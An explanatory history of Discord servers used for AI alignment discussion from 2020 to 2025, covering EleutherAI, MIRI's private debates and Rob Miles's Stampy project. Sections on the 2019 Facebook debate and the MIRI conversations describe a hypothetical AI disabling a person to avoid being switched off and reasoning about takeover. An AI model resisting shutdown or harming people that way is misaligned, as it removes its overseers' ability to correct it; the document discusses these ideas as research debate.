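# Discord servers as venues for AI alignment discussion, 2020 to 2025

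## Where alignment was discussed before 2020, and how Discord differs

AI alignment is the problem of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend, even when the systems become very capable. This is difficult partly because designers have to turn an intention into something a machine can optimise, and they rarely manage to write down everything they care about. Researchers, students and hobbyists have argued about the problem mostly in writing and online. Some of that argument took place on Discord from 2020, starting on the server of EleutherAI, a volunteer research group. Discord is a chat platform that a small game studio released in May 2015 for people who play games together. A Discord "server" is a community space, not a computer. People join it through an invitation link, and its owners divide it into chat rooms called channels.

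### Essays, quick exchange and shared drafts around 2019

Long-form writing about alignment appeared mostly on LessWrong, a public forum about improving human reasoning, and on its sister site for alignment researchers, the Alignment Forum. According to the EA Forum's *AI Alignment Forum* entry, the Alignment Forum replaced the Agent Foundations Forum, which dated from around 2015. Its developers announced a beta version on 10 July 2018 and launched the site under its present name on 29 October 2018.

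Only 50 to 100 people could post and comment directly on the Alignment Forum, according to its *How do I get started in AI Alignment research*, and they came from organisations such as OpenAI, DeepMind and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). Everyone else wrote on LessWrong. The two sites shared accounts. The software copied every Alignment Forum post and comment to LessWrong, and members could promote good LessWrong material to the Alignment Forum. The founders hoped this would let specialists talk to each other without shutting newcomers out. They did not expect much traffic. When 34 people invited to the beta predicted how much they would write, the total came to about one post and three comments a day.

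In *The Alignment Forum should have more transparent membership standards*, the writer complained that the forum's moderators had refused them membership after a long and opaque process. The writer had co-written a 2021 review of papers on interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained neural network and why it gives the outputs it does). The review appeared on the Alignment Forum, but the writer could not answer comments on it there.

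People used Facebook, Twitter and Slack, a workplace chat platform, for quicker exchanges. The best-preserved Facebook example dates from October 2019, when Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Facebook, posted an article arguing that people need not fear an AI takeover. Stuart Russell, Yoshua Bengio and other researchers disputed it in the comments. The Next Web covered the argument in *Why Facebook’s AI guru isn’t scared of killer robots* (2019). A forum member copied the whole exchange to the Alignment Forum "for posterity", under the title *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, which makes it much easier to find today.

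Facebook also had standing groups. *Lots of links*, a directory by Linsefors last updated in December 2024, lists two called AI Safety Discussion, one mainly for people with some background and the other open to beginners. The directory describes its own Twitter section as very incomplete, and Twitter is generally the hardest of these venues to reconstruct. On Slack, a training project called Road to AI Safety Excellence had its own workspace (a space much like a Discord server). A later workspace, the AI Alignment Slack, outgrew the others. *In-person AI safety communities*, a 2026 directory that also covers online groups, describes it as the biggest real-time online community of people interested in AI safety.

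Much of the serious discussion took place in private documents that outsiders could not read. The person who started the LessWrong thread *Why is so much discussion happening in private Google Docs* had noticed that draft articles on AI safety, shared by invitation, often drew ten times as many comments as a typical Alignment Forum post, some of them from people who almost never wrote in public. Many of those comments never reached the final article. Among the reasons people gave in reply were that it is easy to comment on a particular line, that authors can choose the best critics, and that only a few colleagues see any mistakes. One person defended the practice as a sensible division of labour between rough drafts and finished work, but conceded that it could exclude people without a network. The person who started the thread had gained access to a couple of important drafts only after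 hearing of them by accident and asking for an invitation.

### The LessWrong Slack and the hunt for chat servers

LessWrong had a chat room on IRC, an older text-chat system. Eliezer Yudkowsky, the forum's founder, stressed in a February 2010 note that the channel was unofficial and warned that a regular chat channel might take up too much of its readers' lives. The LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong IRC Chatroom* page preserves the note.

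On 4 September 2015, in *Lesswrong real time chat*, a member called Elo announced a Slack workspace that had been on trial by private invitation for about two weeks. The only condition of entry was a willingness to be charitable in conversation (Elo, 2015). AI was one of more than a dozen topics, alongside parenting, film making and travel. Early users liked the separate channels, which let one group talk about relationships while another swapped productivity tips. Joining was clumsier because Slack admitted people only by email invitation. Each newcomer had to send Elo an address in a private message, and the first commenter had trouble working out how to do this.

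Slack could also stop a large community from growing. Benigeri (2015), in *Reactiflux is moving to Discord*, described how, after a group of web programmers reached 7,500 members, Slack disabled new invitations, citing performance problems. The group moved to Discord in October 2015. It had nothing to do with AI, and nobody seems to have recorded LessWrong's Slack reaching a similar limit.

Use of the LessWrong Slack workspace declined. Its members were still exchanging 1,500 to 2,500 messages a week in November 2019, according to the LessWrong Wiki's *Less Wrong Slack*. By 10 April 2024 they were exchanging between zero and 200. Some old friends still dropped in, but the organisers had closed the workspace to new members because so few people used it. The wiki entry adds, "We mostly use other servers," without naming them. Members may have moved to Discord, but that sentence is weak evidence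 that they did.

A LessWrong server on Discord already existed by then. The announcement, *LessWrong Discord*, appears from its comments to date from 2017. Its author chose Discord because people were already there. Servers for the blog Slate Star Codex and for a circle of Tumblr users had filled up while LessWrong's IRC, Skype and Facebook groups stagnated. The first person to object complained that Discord was closed-source, had no encryption and had been made fashionable by gamers, and that another chat room would split the community again. The objector preferred Matrix, an open protocol that can connect to both IRC and Slack. The server's founder agreed with much of this and predicted that Discord would probably die once its investors lost patience, but replied that a community has to exist before anyone can move it somewhere better.

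By 2019 there were many chat rooms but no good list of them. In *What LessWrong/Rationality/EA chat-servers exist that newcomers can join*, a LessWrong user wrote that newcomers kept asking how to start taking part, that chat rooms had historically been one of the easiest ways to do so, and that somebody should collect them in one place. ("EA" is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) The fullest reply came from a person who ran two of the servers. This person said that people had created between ten and a hundred Discord servers for the LessWrong crowd within two years, and that as of 31 March 2019 only three averaged more than 2,000 lines a day: those of Slate Star Codex, of a forum for "rational" fiction, and the respondent's own. The LessWrong server, EA Corner and MIRIxDiscord (named after MIRI) were much quieter, although the respondent thought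 them closer to the community's core interests.

These counts come from one administrator, who had a stake in them, but the gap is still wide. The LessWrong Slack's figure for that November works out to roughly 210 to 360 messages a day, well under a fifth of the daily volume on the busiest Discord servers in the spring.

On 14 August 2021 somebody opened a similar thread for effective altruists, *What EA online chat spaces exist*, and a commenter pointed to the LessWrong one. A later list, *Short list of public rationalist online discussion groups*, included only three and noted that people in one group were occasionally surprised to learn that others existed.

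### How a Discord server works

Discord's help pages compare a server to a giant tree house in which each channel is a room. Anyone can create a server for free. The owner invites people by sharing a link, which lets anyone with an account join within a minute, and nobody has to collect email addresses. The owner can publish the link or send it only to a few friends, so Discord hosts both open and closed communities.

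Each channel usually covers one subject and has a name with a hash sign, such as #alignment. Text channels show messages in order of arrival, with the newest at the bottom. Members can join a voice channel at any time to talk, and since August 2019 they have been able to stream their screens to others in the channel, so a server can host reading groups and lectures.

Roles are labels that administrators attach to members. A role can grant or block access to particular channels, give a member moderator powers, or just change the colour of their name. EA Corner gave a special colour to members who donated a tenth of their income or worked directly on effective altruist causes. Bots are programs with their own accounts that greet new members, remove spam, play music or answer questions.

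Discord requires users to register but not to use their real names. Members can use one pseudonym across the platform and a different one on each server, according to a comparison with IRC on the *Discord* page of the Geohashing wiki, a hobbyist site. The company rarely takes part in moderation, so a server's tone depends largely on the people who run it.

In 2020, Discord servers had only scrolling channels. Two features that make Discord somewhat more like a forum came after the first alignment servers. On 17 August 2021, Discord switched on threads, which are side conversations that branch off from a channel, for all of its "Community" servers. In September 2022, it added forum channels, in which every topic has its own title and page.

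### One question, asked on a forum and in a chat

Newcomers to alignment often ask why people could not simply switch off a machine that misbehaves. LeCun argued in the 2019 Facebook debate that they could. He said a robot loses its interest in self-preservation once it has fetched the coffee, and then "You can turn it off."

LeCun was responding to a toy model that Russell had put forward earlier in the comments. In the model, a robot receives a reward of 1 for fetching coffee and no other reward. There is some probability *p* that a person switches it off first, so if the robot leaves the person alone, its expected reward is 1 − *p*. If the robot also has a button that disables the person without reducing its reward, pressing it raises the expected reward to 1. The best plan for getting coffee therefore includes pressing the button, however small *p* is, even though nobody has given the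 robot a fear of death or a wish for power. This is an example of what researchers call instrumental convergence, in which very different goals lead to the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on.

The neuroscientist Tony Zador objected that attacking people is risky for a robot because they retaliate. In the model, pressing the button then carries a penalty *c*, and the robot presses it only if *p* is greater than *c*. LeCun thought designers would have to be very stupid to leave out a safeguard against such behaviour. Russell replied that companies already give powerful systems the wrong objective, citing Facebook's own past practice of maximising clicks.

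A good answer to the beginner's question therefore has several steps, and beginners will get stuck at different ones. A beginner might post the question both on LessWrong and in a busy Discord channel.

A discussion on LessWrong has a title and a web address, so strangers can find it through a search engine years later. When users of Felicifia, a small ethics forum, were asked how they had found it, more than half of those who answered had come across it through Google, according to Reducing Suffering's *Why I Prefer Public Conversations*. A discussion on Discord is visible only to people who have joined the server, and even they have trouble finding old messages. Parrish (2026), in *Some Discord Server Messages Are About To Show Up In Web Search*, reported in October 2026 that messages from "discoverable" servers, which Discord lists publicly, will appear in search results from December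 unless administrators opt out. The change covers answers posted after the middle of the month, according to TechSpot's *Discord will make some channels and messages searchable on Google*, so chat from 2020 to 2025 will still not appear in search results.

A forum post drops off the front page within days but stays open for replies. The thread announcing the LessWrong Discord was still getting them in 2025 or later, when someone answered the founder's prediction that the platform would die by linking to news that Discord was preparing to go public. In chat, new messages push earlier ones out of view. If a server's 2,000 lines a day were all in one channel, a screen of thirty lines would be replaced in about 22 minutes. Threads slow this down but don't prevent it. By default, a thread leaves the channel list after 24 hours of inactivity, according to Drexel CCI's *Discord -- Threads*, though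 members can still open it from the message where it began. OpenAI also moved its user community from Slack to a forum so that messages would persist. A reply in *Is there any official slack channel I can join* cites the forum's "unlimited, searchable message history".

Forum readers vote on posts, and the resulting score, called karma, determines how prominently a post appears. As of May 2018, the rules on the neighbouring EA Forum's *What is effective altruism* page defined karma as upvotes minus downvotes and required users to have five points before posting an article. LessWrong gives extra weight to the votes of trusted members. Our beginner's question might get a low score because it had been asked before, but a reader could still see which answers others had found convincing. Discord channels don't rank messages by votes. Members can add an emoji to a message, but this doesn't move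 it up the page, and the beginner learns what people think from whether anyone replies. Replies come from whoever happens to be online, who may be an expert or may have joined last week.

A commenter in the Google Docs thread estimated that polishing a comment for a public forum took three to five times as long as leaving a rough one in a shared draft, and that this often removed the desire to comment at all. Much of the extra time went into qualifications meant to keep strangers from mistaking a loose remark for a confident forecast. Chat takes less effort because the beginner can type a single line under a pseudonym, and an answerer can ask which step of Russell's argument seems wrong before explaining any of it. But an open server is still full of strangers, so it offers less of the safety that the commenter valued in a draft shared among people who knew each other. Someone also has to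 type the answer again when the next newcomer asks the same question.

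## Open and private servers, 2020 to mid-2022: EleutherAI and MIRI

EleutherAI grew out of a conversation on Shawn Presser's Discord server, which had channels about text-generating AI. In 2020 OpenAI announced GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion parameters (the numbers a network adjusts as it learns), which outsiders could use only with OpenAI's permission. Connor Leahy had seen a paper that made training such a model look almost possible, and he said so on the server, apparently as a joke. A member called bmk answered, "this but unironically". EleutherAI (2021) told the story in a retrospective on its first anniversary.

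As a student, Leahy had tried to replicate GPT-2, and he still had access to TPUs, Google's chips for training neural networks. The group filled up its hosts' channels and opened its own server in July 2020. The members first called it LibreAI and soon renamed it EleutherAI, after the ancient Greek word for liberty. EleutherAI now names Leahy, Sid Black and Leo Gao as its founders. They wanted to reproduce GPT-3 in the open and did not expect to get very far. Their largest model of this period, GPT-NeoX-20B, came out in February 2022 with about a ninth of GPT-3's parameters. It was then the largest language model that anyone could freely download.

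Most early members were software engineers, hobbyists or researchers from other fields. One of them, Shivanshu Purohit, heard of the project on another Discord server, was annoyed at having no access to GPT-3, and first focused on AI safety after joining. A member called Zermelane found it unnerving that people would discuss a good benchmark result and then joke just as happily about AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people at most mental work) taking the Earth apart.

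### Research in open channels

Anyone who joined EleutherAI's public Discord server could immediately read and write in almost every channel, including those where research was under way. Administrators and moderators kept a few private channels, and there was no formal membership. Phang, Bradley and colleagues (2022), in *EleutherAI*, compared the server to a laboratory where anyone can wander the halls and listen to people at work. They knew of no other major lab that did most of its research this way. BigScience, a large collaboration on open language models, used an invitation-only Slack workspace. LAION, another open research group, had a public Discord server but did much of its work in private threads and on a second, closed server.

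A project usually began with a question from one member, often after a new paper came out. That person ran the first experiments alone, then recruited volunteers if others showed interest. Once they had decided what to do, they could ask for time on EleutherAI's shared processors, and the project might get its own channel. People outside the project read that channel for news, and sometimes fixed a problem or offered expertise. Members announced finished work to the whole server.

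In spring 2021 EleutherAI members developed VQGAN-CLIP, a method for generating and editing images from written descriptions, and shared it as a notebook that anyone could run. Other people quickly produced variants. The group didn't write a paper about it until about a year later, and EleutherAI joked in its second retrospective that people had used the method a billion times by then. In another project, two members began in January 2021 to replicate AlphaFold2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. Their channel attracted biologists and chemists, and by June the group was big enough to move to its own server.

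Phang and colleagues thought that openness made it easier to recruit people, and that Discord's association with gaming kept the tone light. Members felt free to mention half-tested guesses and failed experiments, which researchers seldom publish. Phang and colleagues were assessing their own community and had no comparison group, but they also acknowledged drawbacks. Volunteers lost interest, delivered late or didn't deliver at all. Outsiders could take an idea from a channel and publish it without credit, and a well-funded lab could carry it out faster. Members sometimes cited their own tweets or blogged about unpublished findings to correct the record. This didn't always work, and they decided to accept losing some credit.

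They also worried that some discussion should not be public. The group could think hard before releasing a model, but it could not scrutinize every chat message as closely, so it relied on community norms. An episode in 2021 shows how little time there might be. On 19 July OpenAI released several image generators, apparently believing that they could only draw things from a fixed list of categories. Within six days an EleutherAI member, RiversHaveWings, had worked out how to steer them with text, which EleutherAI described as a success.

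### From one alignment channel to many

Alignment discussion at EleutherAI started in a single channel, #alignment, where members talked about the subject while working on other projects. As the core members took it more seriously, they added channels for different parts of it, according to EleutherAI's *The past and future of AI alignment at Eleuther*. The split had probably begun by July 2021, because EleutherAI's essay *why release a large language model*, already online by then, invited readers to bring their questions to #alignment-general.

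The conversation ranged from interpretability to infinite ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes of infinite value. One message on infinite ethics, from a member called AI_WAIFU, concerned an agent that chooses the policy π that maximises the sum of *P(M)* × *U(M(π))* over possible worlds *M*. Here *P(M)* is the probability of each world, and *U* scores the result. If some worlds contain unlimited amounts of what the agent wants (catgirls, in the example), the sum can diverge, leaving no best policy. AI_WAIFU suggested rescaling the scores within each world, so that the best result any policy can achieve there counts as 1 and the worst as 0. The agent would then pursue infinite quantities where they exist and finite ones where they don't.

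AI_WAIFU had not proved that this worked, and rescaling has the awkward effect of removing the size of the stakes. For example, with two equally likely worlds and only two policies, policy A might gain one unit in the first world and nothing in the second, while policy B gains nothing in the first and a million units in the second. After rescaling, both score 0.5, so the agent is indifferent between them. The message was three paragraphs long, and anyone on the server could point out the problem.

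Reading groups gave the discussion more structure, and EleutherAI considered them probably the most notable success of this period. One introduced newer members to the field using a version of Richard Ngo's alignment curriculum that members had adapted from the AGI safety fundamentals course in Cambridge. Another read new interpretability papers and invited their authors to present them. These were among the few regular voice sessions on the server, which otherwise relied on text so that people in distant time zones could follow.

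Some of this reached the forums. *Thoughts on the Alignment Implications of Scaling Language Models* (leogao, 2021) appeared on LessWrong on 2 June 2021, and a moderator added it to the Alignment Forum. EleutherAI called the post its first contribution to the wider alignment community, although Leo Gao, who wrote it, stressed that the views were personal. Gao wanted to share intuitions that people who trained large models had and other alignment researchers might lack. Gao worried that a language model may spend a long time on surface patterns and then improve at reasoning with little warning, because getting the grammar right improves its training score more than getting the facts or the logic right. Gao proposed looking inside a trained model for a representation of human values that could guide another system, and gave the idea about a 10% chance of working.

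Members also won prizes and honourable mentions in the contest on eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), which the Alignment Research Center ran in early 2022. ELK is the problem of getting an AI system to report what it knows when people cannot check the answer themselves.

### The lull of 2022

After releasing GPT-NeoX-20B, EleutherAI went so quiet between April and July 2022 that members sometimes wondered whether the group was finished. Several leaders had left, and many of those who remained were working on projects based elsewhere. Each departure made the server less active, and therefore less attractive to the people still there.

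Leahy and Black had co-founded Conjecture, an alignment company in London, which launched officially in March. The retrospective gives the practical reason that "you can't really get people to do boring things" without paying them. Gao joined OpenAI to pursue alignment research and kept contributing to the alignment channels. Ben Wang, who had led work on GPT-J, also joined OpenAI, but to work on language models. Stability AI hired most of the people with text-to-image experience. Stella Biderman, who stayed, came to agree with Leahy that the group was too chaotic. It was teaching volunteers skills worth hundreds of thousands of dollars a year and then asking them to work for free. Biderman spent the summer planning a non-profit institute, and activity picked up from August.

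### Did the server help capabilities more than safety?

By then people had been arguing for some time about whether EleutherAI was making AI safer or just more powerful. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes grants for reducing risks from AI, turned down an application from Leahy for EleutherAI, according to Oliver Habryka, who was involved in the decision. *Integrity in AI Governance and Advocacy*, a 2023 dialogue between Habryka and OliviaJ, a former Conjecture employee, includes an email in which he told Eliezer Yudkowsky that the fund saw EleutherAI's work as mostly "capabilities-research" but would have considered paying some of the same people to work on alignment. He complained that Leahy had then told others a different story, in which Open Philanthropy, a much larger grantmaker, had refused because it did not fund alignment research at such an early stage. The dialogue does not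 include Leahy's own account.

EleutherAI had already made its case for releasing models in the 2021 essay. It argued that some safety research, especially interpretability, requires access to the model, and that some abilities appear only in large models. It also argued that more than 99% of the damage from GPT-3 had happened when OpenAI published its paper, because the paper showed how simple the method was. If volunteers with donated computers could copy it, so could any well-funded group. EleutherAI added that holding models back would not protect public debate from machine-written propaganda, since troll farms were already cheap. But it said it would not release a model with a quadrillion parameters, because nobody could know what such a model might do.

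The argument is stronger for GPT-3 itself than for everything that came after it. Access also helps people who have no interest in safety, and the essay hardly considers what a large community of skilled model-builders might go on to do. *Critiques of prominent AI safety labs*, a 2023 post by two anonymous writers that was mainly about Conjecture, made a similar criticism. It argued that EleutherAI had mostly failed in its safety aims and had accelerated capabilities by helping to create Stability AI, whose founder, Emad Mostaque, was active on the server and recruited much of his first team there. It also acknowledged that safety researchers had made good use of GPT-J. Conjecture called the post a "hit piece" and objected that it treated a difficult judgement about releasing small models as recklessness.

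Michaël Trazzi, who had interviewed Leahy for three hours, tried to quantify EleutherAI's effects in a LessWrong comment. He set the harm from publishing the GPT-3 paper at −1 and gave each effect a range that he thought was 80% likely to contain the true value.

| Effect | Low | High |
|---|---:|---:|
| Publishing the Pile, a large training dataset | −0.4 | −0.1 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in scaling | −0.1 | −0.025 |
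| Harm from future open models | −1 | −0.1 |
| Publishing GPT-J | −0.4 | 0.2 |
| Interesting machine-learning researchers in alignment | 0.2 | 1 |
| Four of the five core members moving to alignment work | 0.25 | 1 |
| Interesting alignment researchers in present-day methods | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A shared space for both groups | 0.35 | 0.8 |
| Total | −1 | 3.275 |

Trazzi concluded that EleutherAI was "plausibly net good". He got the total's range by adding the low ends and the high ends of the individual ranges, which he admitted is not how probability works. If the errors in the eight estimates were independent and the ranges roughly symmetrical, the 80% range for the total would be narrower, from about 0.3 to 2.0. But every estimate is one person's guess, and the table has no separate row for Stability AI. The last effect in the table comes from the server itself, which probably contributed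 to several others too. Anyone who thinks conversation there changed few careers will therefore get a much lower total.

Nora Belrose, who took up interpretability work at EleutherAI after the lull, wrote in the group's second retrospective that too many people concerned with alignment thought open models either sped up AGI or helped the wrong people. She disagreed strongly, and valued EleutherAI as the most transparent organisation in the field. She didn't answer either worry in detail, but said she could not have done her research without the group's volunteers and computing power.

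Open Philanthropy later recommended a grant of $2.6 million over three years for EleutherAI's interpretability research. EleutherAI's head announced this in a comment on Habryka's account and described the application as pleasant and easy. The grant was for a later programme under new leadership, so it is little evidence of whether the early models were a good idea. It is also consistent with Habryka's memory that the fund told Leahy it would consider paying for alignment research but not for EleutherAI as a whole.

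### MIRI's private channels

In September 2021 MIRI, the research institute where Yudkowsky worked, set up several Discord channels for a much smaller group than EleutherAI's. Unlike at EleutherAI, outsiders could not post. Yudkowsky thought alignment was extremely difficult, and MIRI wanted to find out where he disagreed with the many researchers elsewhere who were more hopeful. The first debate was between Yudkowsky and Ngo, with MIRI's Nate Soares as moderator. Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center, Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, Rohin Shah of DeepMind and others joined later. The published logs list eleven participants.

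Ngo and Yudkowsky began on 5 September by discussing whether AI could do much of the alignment work itself. Yudkowsky expected that, even if things went well, only a few groups would have AGI for the first three months to two years, after which it would spread widely enough for somebody to destroy the world. One of those groups would have to use its AGI to prevent this, in what he called a "pivotal act". His deliberately unrealistic example was building tiny self-replicating machines that melt every graphics processor on Earth. Ngo suggested that the act could be to make faster progress on alignment than humans can. Yudkowsky replied that this was more dangerous than building the machines, because the AI would have to write AI code and model human psychology in great detail.

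Ngo thought that solving intellectual problems differed in an important way from pursuing outcomes in the world. He thought an AI that had learned mainly to predict might understand far more than people do without having much drive to act. Yudkowsky replied that training a system to drive red cars very well also gives it nearly everything it needs to drive blue ones. In his view, the thinking that solves hard scientific problems overlaps in a similar way with the thinking that would let an AI take over.

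Ngo then asked about an AI trained only to prove theorems, and pointed out that GPT-3 could do some reasoning while showing little sign of pursuing goals. Yudkowsky replied that GPT-3 relied on huge numbers of memorised, shallow patterns. He accepted that a shallow system might prove one theorem slightly beyond human reach, but did not think that helping to solve alignment was a similar task. After a little over an hour, Ngo asked what scientific ability and the ability to take over had in common. The argument depended on the answer, which Yudkowsky said he had not had much luck explaining to anyone.

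Yudkowsky later thought the format had caused some of the trouble. He had come with points he wanted to make, so he sometimes seemed to be dodging the questions Ngo had brought. He also asked readers not to describe any of his replies as his "main" argument, because he chose each reply to suit the person he was talking to.

Rob Bensinger edited and posted the logs, and Matthew Graves helped with formatting, according to *2021 MIRI Conversations*. The editors corrected typos, clarified a few sentences, added links and figures, and moved some messages for readability. They removed the names of people who did not want to appear but otherwise cut nothing substantive. They also included summaries and comments from Google Docs. MIRI called the results "deliberately highly unedited and raw" and published them on its blog, LessWrong, the Alignment Forum and the EA Forum. The opening log includes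 a note from 6 November, so readers waited at least two months to see it.

As a result, anyone can now follow MIRI's private debate almost minute by minute, while only people who join EleutherAI's server can see most of its public discussion. Publication also let outsiders join the argument. On LessWrong, one reader said that Yudkowsky's case still wasn't clear and asked somebody to rephrase it. Another explained that nearly any demanding long-term goal will reward competence, whereas very few will reward good values, and the first reader moved towards Yudkowsky's view. The series ended with a debate between Shah and Yudkowsky, then an open question session that Ngo, Christiano and Soares also joined.

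## Servers for newcomers and volunteers: Rob Miles's community and Alignment Ecosystem Development

Rob Miles, who explains AI safety on YouTube, wanted a place for people who had only watched a video on the subject. Most people in MIRI's channels had worked on alignment for years, and EleutherAI's server already had research under way when newcomers joined. By 2021, some of Miles's videos on technical topics had close to a million views. He lived on donations from viewers and a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund, which turned down EleutherAI.

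Miles started a Discord server because he thought his audience had nowhere to go after watching his videos. In *AI Safety and Solutions* (2021), an episode of the Clearer Thinking podcast, he said that viewers enjoyed a video, perhaps had something to talk about at dinner parties, and went on with their lives. YouTube's comment section was too poor a forum to keep them involved.

### Answering YouTube comments

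In the episode, released on 23 May 2021, Miles described the server as very new, so it probably dates from late 2020 or early 2021. At first he admitted only his Patreon supporters, and about a hundred had joined. He said he might open it to others before the episode was released, but it is unclear when he did. For a time, people who wanted to help with the server's main project had to message one of its organisers for an invitation. By early 2023 the organisers were publicly inviting anyone interested to join.

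Most of the early activity centered on Stampy, a bot that Miles named after an imaginary stamp-collecting machine from an old video. Every few hours, Stampy took a question from the comments under Miles's videos and posted it in a channel. Members with very different levels of expertise discussed each question until they agreed on an answer.

One of them might have borrowed an argument Miles made on the podcast. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, plays far better than any human, but its owners can switch it off because it plans only moves in the game. A more general system can plan to avoid being switched off, like the coffee-fetching robot in Russell's model.

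Stampy could then post the answer on YouTube, but only after members had put enough stamp emoji on it. Stamps counted for more if they came from someone whose own answers had earned many stamps. Everyone's score therefore depended on everyone else's, as websites' scores do in PageRank, Google's original method for ranking them. Such scores can be calculated by solving a set of simultaneous equations. Miles fixed his own score at 1, because it was his channel and he wanted his idea of a good answer to prevail.

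In a simplified version, members pass their scores on to the people they stamp, in proportion to the stamps they give. Miles's score is fixed at 1. He gives half his stamps to Ana, Ana gives half of hers to Ben, and Ben gives half of his to Ana. Their other stamps go to people who never stamp Ana or Ben. Ana's score is then *a* = 0.5 + 0.5*b* and Ben's is *b* = 0.5*a*, so Ana has 2/3 and Ben has 1/3. Ben has some influence because Ana has stamped his answers, although Miles never has. Without Miles's fixed score, the first 0.5 would disappear and both scores would drop to zero. Miles had more or less built an equivalent of LessWrong's weighted karma, which Discord lacks.

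### From a question to a page on AISafety.info

A reply under a YouTube video helped one viewer, but others would ask the same question, so the volunteers began keeping their answers on a wiki and then built a website for them, now called AISafety.info. It opens with a few sample questions. Clicking on one reveals its answer and related questions, and readers can search for others in their own words. According to AISafety.info's 2023 funding application, *Creating an interactive FAQ to explain existential risk from AI*, a volunteer known as plex, who had more than ten years' experience managing communities, kept the project going from about the spring of 2021.

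By then a question went through several stages before it became a page:

1. The question arrived from YouTube, from a thread on LessWrong or from a reader who had searched the site and found nothing.
2. A volunteer joined the #editing channel on Miles's server and wrote a draft, usually in a Google Doc.
3. The writer tagged @feedback in the channel, which alerted people who had offered to comment on drafts. They could earn stamps for helpful comments.
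4. After revising the draft, the writer tagged @reviewer to start the review on the site.

These steps come from the announcement *AI Safety Info Distillation Fellowship*, which invited people to apply for paid work by following them. "Distillation" means turning scattered or difficult material into a short explanation. A student group in Norway had tried a version with four volunteers, all new to AI, who spent three hours a week on it for six weeks. The volunteers found it more engaging than ordinary study, and the developers got ideas for new features from watching them use the software.

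The LessWrong threads let people ask basic questions without embarrassment. A member had opened one in June 2022 that drew 526 comments, and Miles's team began its own series in July. The team told people not to worry about searching for an answer first, asked readers to think very carefully before downvoting a question, and said it would use the material for Stampy. It described the threads as roughly monthly, but LessWrong's *AI Questions Open Threads* lists seven up to July 2023, closer to one every two months. Together they drew 542 comments, barely more than the June 2022 thread alone. The first got 132 and the last 41, although some of the discussion happened on copies posted to the EA Forum.

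Some of these questions had no settled answer. One person asked why alignment researchers talk about human values and leave out animals. Several people replied that the hard part is aligning an AI with anyone at all, and that extending this to others is comparatively easy. The questioner was unconvinced, saying that many people would gladly use an obedient AI to hurt others. Miles answered that a single person already has conflicting wants, so extending a method that could satisfy all of them to cover everybody would be only a difference of degree. The questioner guessed that Miles thought aligning an AI with one person would solve more than half of the problem, and gave their own estimate as under 20%.

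People in a chat or comment thread can leave such a disagreement unresolved, but an editor writing a single page has to decide how much of it to include. In its application, AISafety.info acknowledged that the site could lead people to make bad decisions if it spreads views that are common among AI safety researchers but turn out to be wrong.

### Paid editors and an appeal for money

The first fellowship, in spring 2023, offered up to five writers $2,500 a month for three months of full-time work. Rick Schwall's organisation, Saving Humanity from Homo Sapiens, paid for it. The second ran from 3 July to 2 October. The organisers chose its fellows mainly through a three-day "write-a-thon" in June, held on Discord and in an online meeting space, with a top prize of $1,000. They had received about $46,000 from Schwall's organisation and $54,000 from the Long-Term Future Fund for the two rounds.

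The site had 280 live answers when the team announced a "soft launch" on 5 October 2023. Dividing the grant money by that number gives about $360 per answer, a crude figure because volunteers wrote some answers unpaid and the team had hundreds more in draft. About 15,000 people had visited the site in the previous 30 days. Steven Kaas, who led the fellows, warned that this number was a poor guide to the longer term, and the team was saving its main publicity for a later video on Miles's channel.

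The written pages covered common questions, and the team built a chatbot, also called Stampy, to answer unusual ones. According to AISafety.info's *How does the Stampy chatbot work?*, it searches a curated collection of articles and blog posts for relevant passages, gives them to a language model to summarise, and shows the summary with links to the sources. The summaries still sometimes contain made-up claims, but readers can check them against the linked sources.

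The project later ran short of money. "Stampy is about to die," the Stampy's AI Safety Info team wrote in *Keep Stampy Alive*, an undated appeal for $40,000. The team had cut spending from about $12,000 a month to $6,000 and was working with a skeleton crew to finish an improved chatbot and a video with Miles. It said $40,000 would last three or four months, which assumes a return to the old level of spending. At the reduced level, the money would last more than six months. The appeal had raised $395, which would cover about two days at the reduced level.

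The project survived in some form. *Volunteer projects*, a page on the related site AISafety.com updated on 24 March 2026, lists AISafety.info as active, with a request that volunteers suggest changes through the Google Doc linked from each article. It also lists a new Discord bot, intended for daily use on Miles's server, that needed a developer to take it over.

### Alignment Ecosystem Development

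Volunteers who liked to write could edit pages, while programmers, designers and organisers could join Alignment Ecosystem Development (AED), a volunteer group in which plex was also a leading figure. AED builds websites and directories for the AI safety field and has its own Discord server. The server hosted a reading group and a monthly call where people could pitch their projects and those with spare time could pick one to join.

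One of AED's early projects was a directory of AI safety communities, kept as an online table that anyone could edit. LessWrong moderators were slow to promote the announcement because they expected such a list to go out of date. A permissions fault initially stopped users from editing the table. After the team fixed it, strangers began adding entries, and plex reported in an update that the list had reached 49 online communities and 12 student groups. A visitor to the announcement later found that its Discord invitation had expired.

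The directory became part of AISafety.com, which lists courses, jobs, funders, events and communities. Søren Elverlin owned the site, paid for it himself and relied heavily on volunteers. Much of the material came from AED. In 2025 Bryce Robertson, who helped run the site, was still replying to LessWrong announcements to say he had added a group to the communities page.

The volunteer page suggests that such work is hard to keep going. In March 2026 it listed 38 projects, of which 18 were active, 16 needed an owner and four were paused, including AED's monthly call. One project without an owner was a community wiki for AI safety knowledge. The wiki's proposer described this knowledge as scattered across private documents and forums.

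Other people also tried to start general meeting places. A software developer announced the Safe AI Community, a Discord server open to people of any background, within a week of starting it. The server had a resource library, a jobs section and a couple of discussion channels, and a professor had already offered to supervise research applications. The founder planned to copy new LessWrong posts into the server automatically to start conversations, and hoped to find funding. It is unclear what happened to the server afterward.

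### Knowledge buried in chat

A directory of servers doesn't help people find past discussions on them. One person who had started a Discord server for a university's effective altruism group wrote a forum post about this problem, prompted by an essay on Reddit. The writer complained that people put great effort into conversations on Discord, but nobody could find the results afterwards. Important knowledge ended up in one long list of messages, and only the regulars knew about it. The writer thought EleutherAI was possibly the strongest example. The writer had also started a blog with a friend so that other people would read the good ideas about philosophy that the friend kept posting on Discord.

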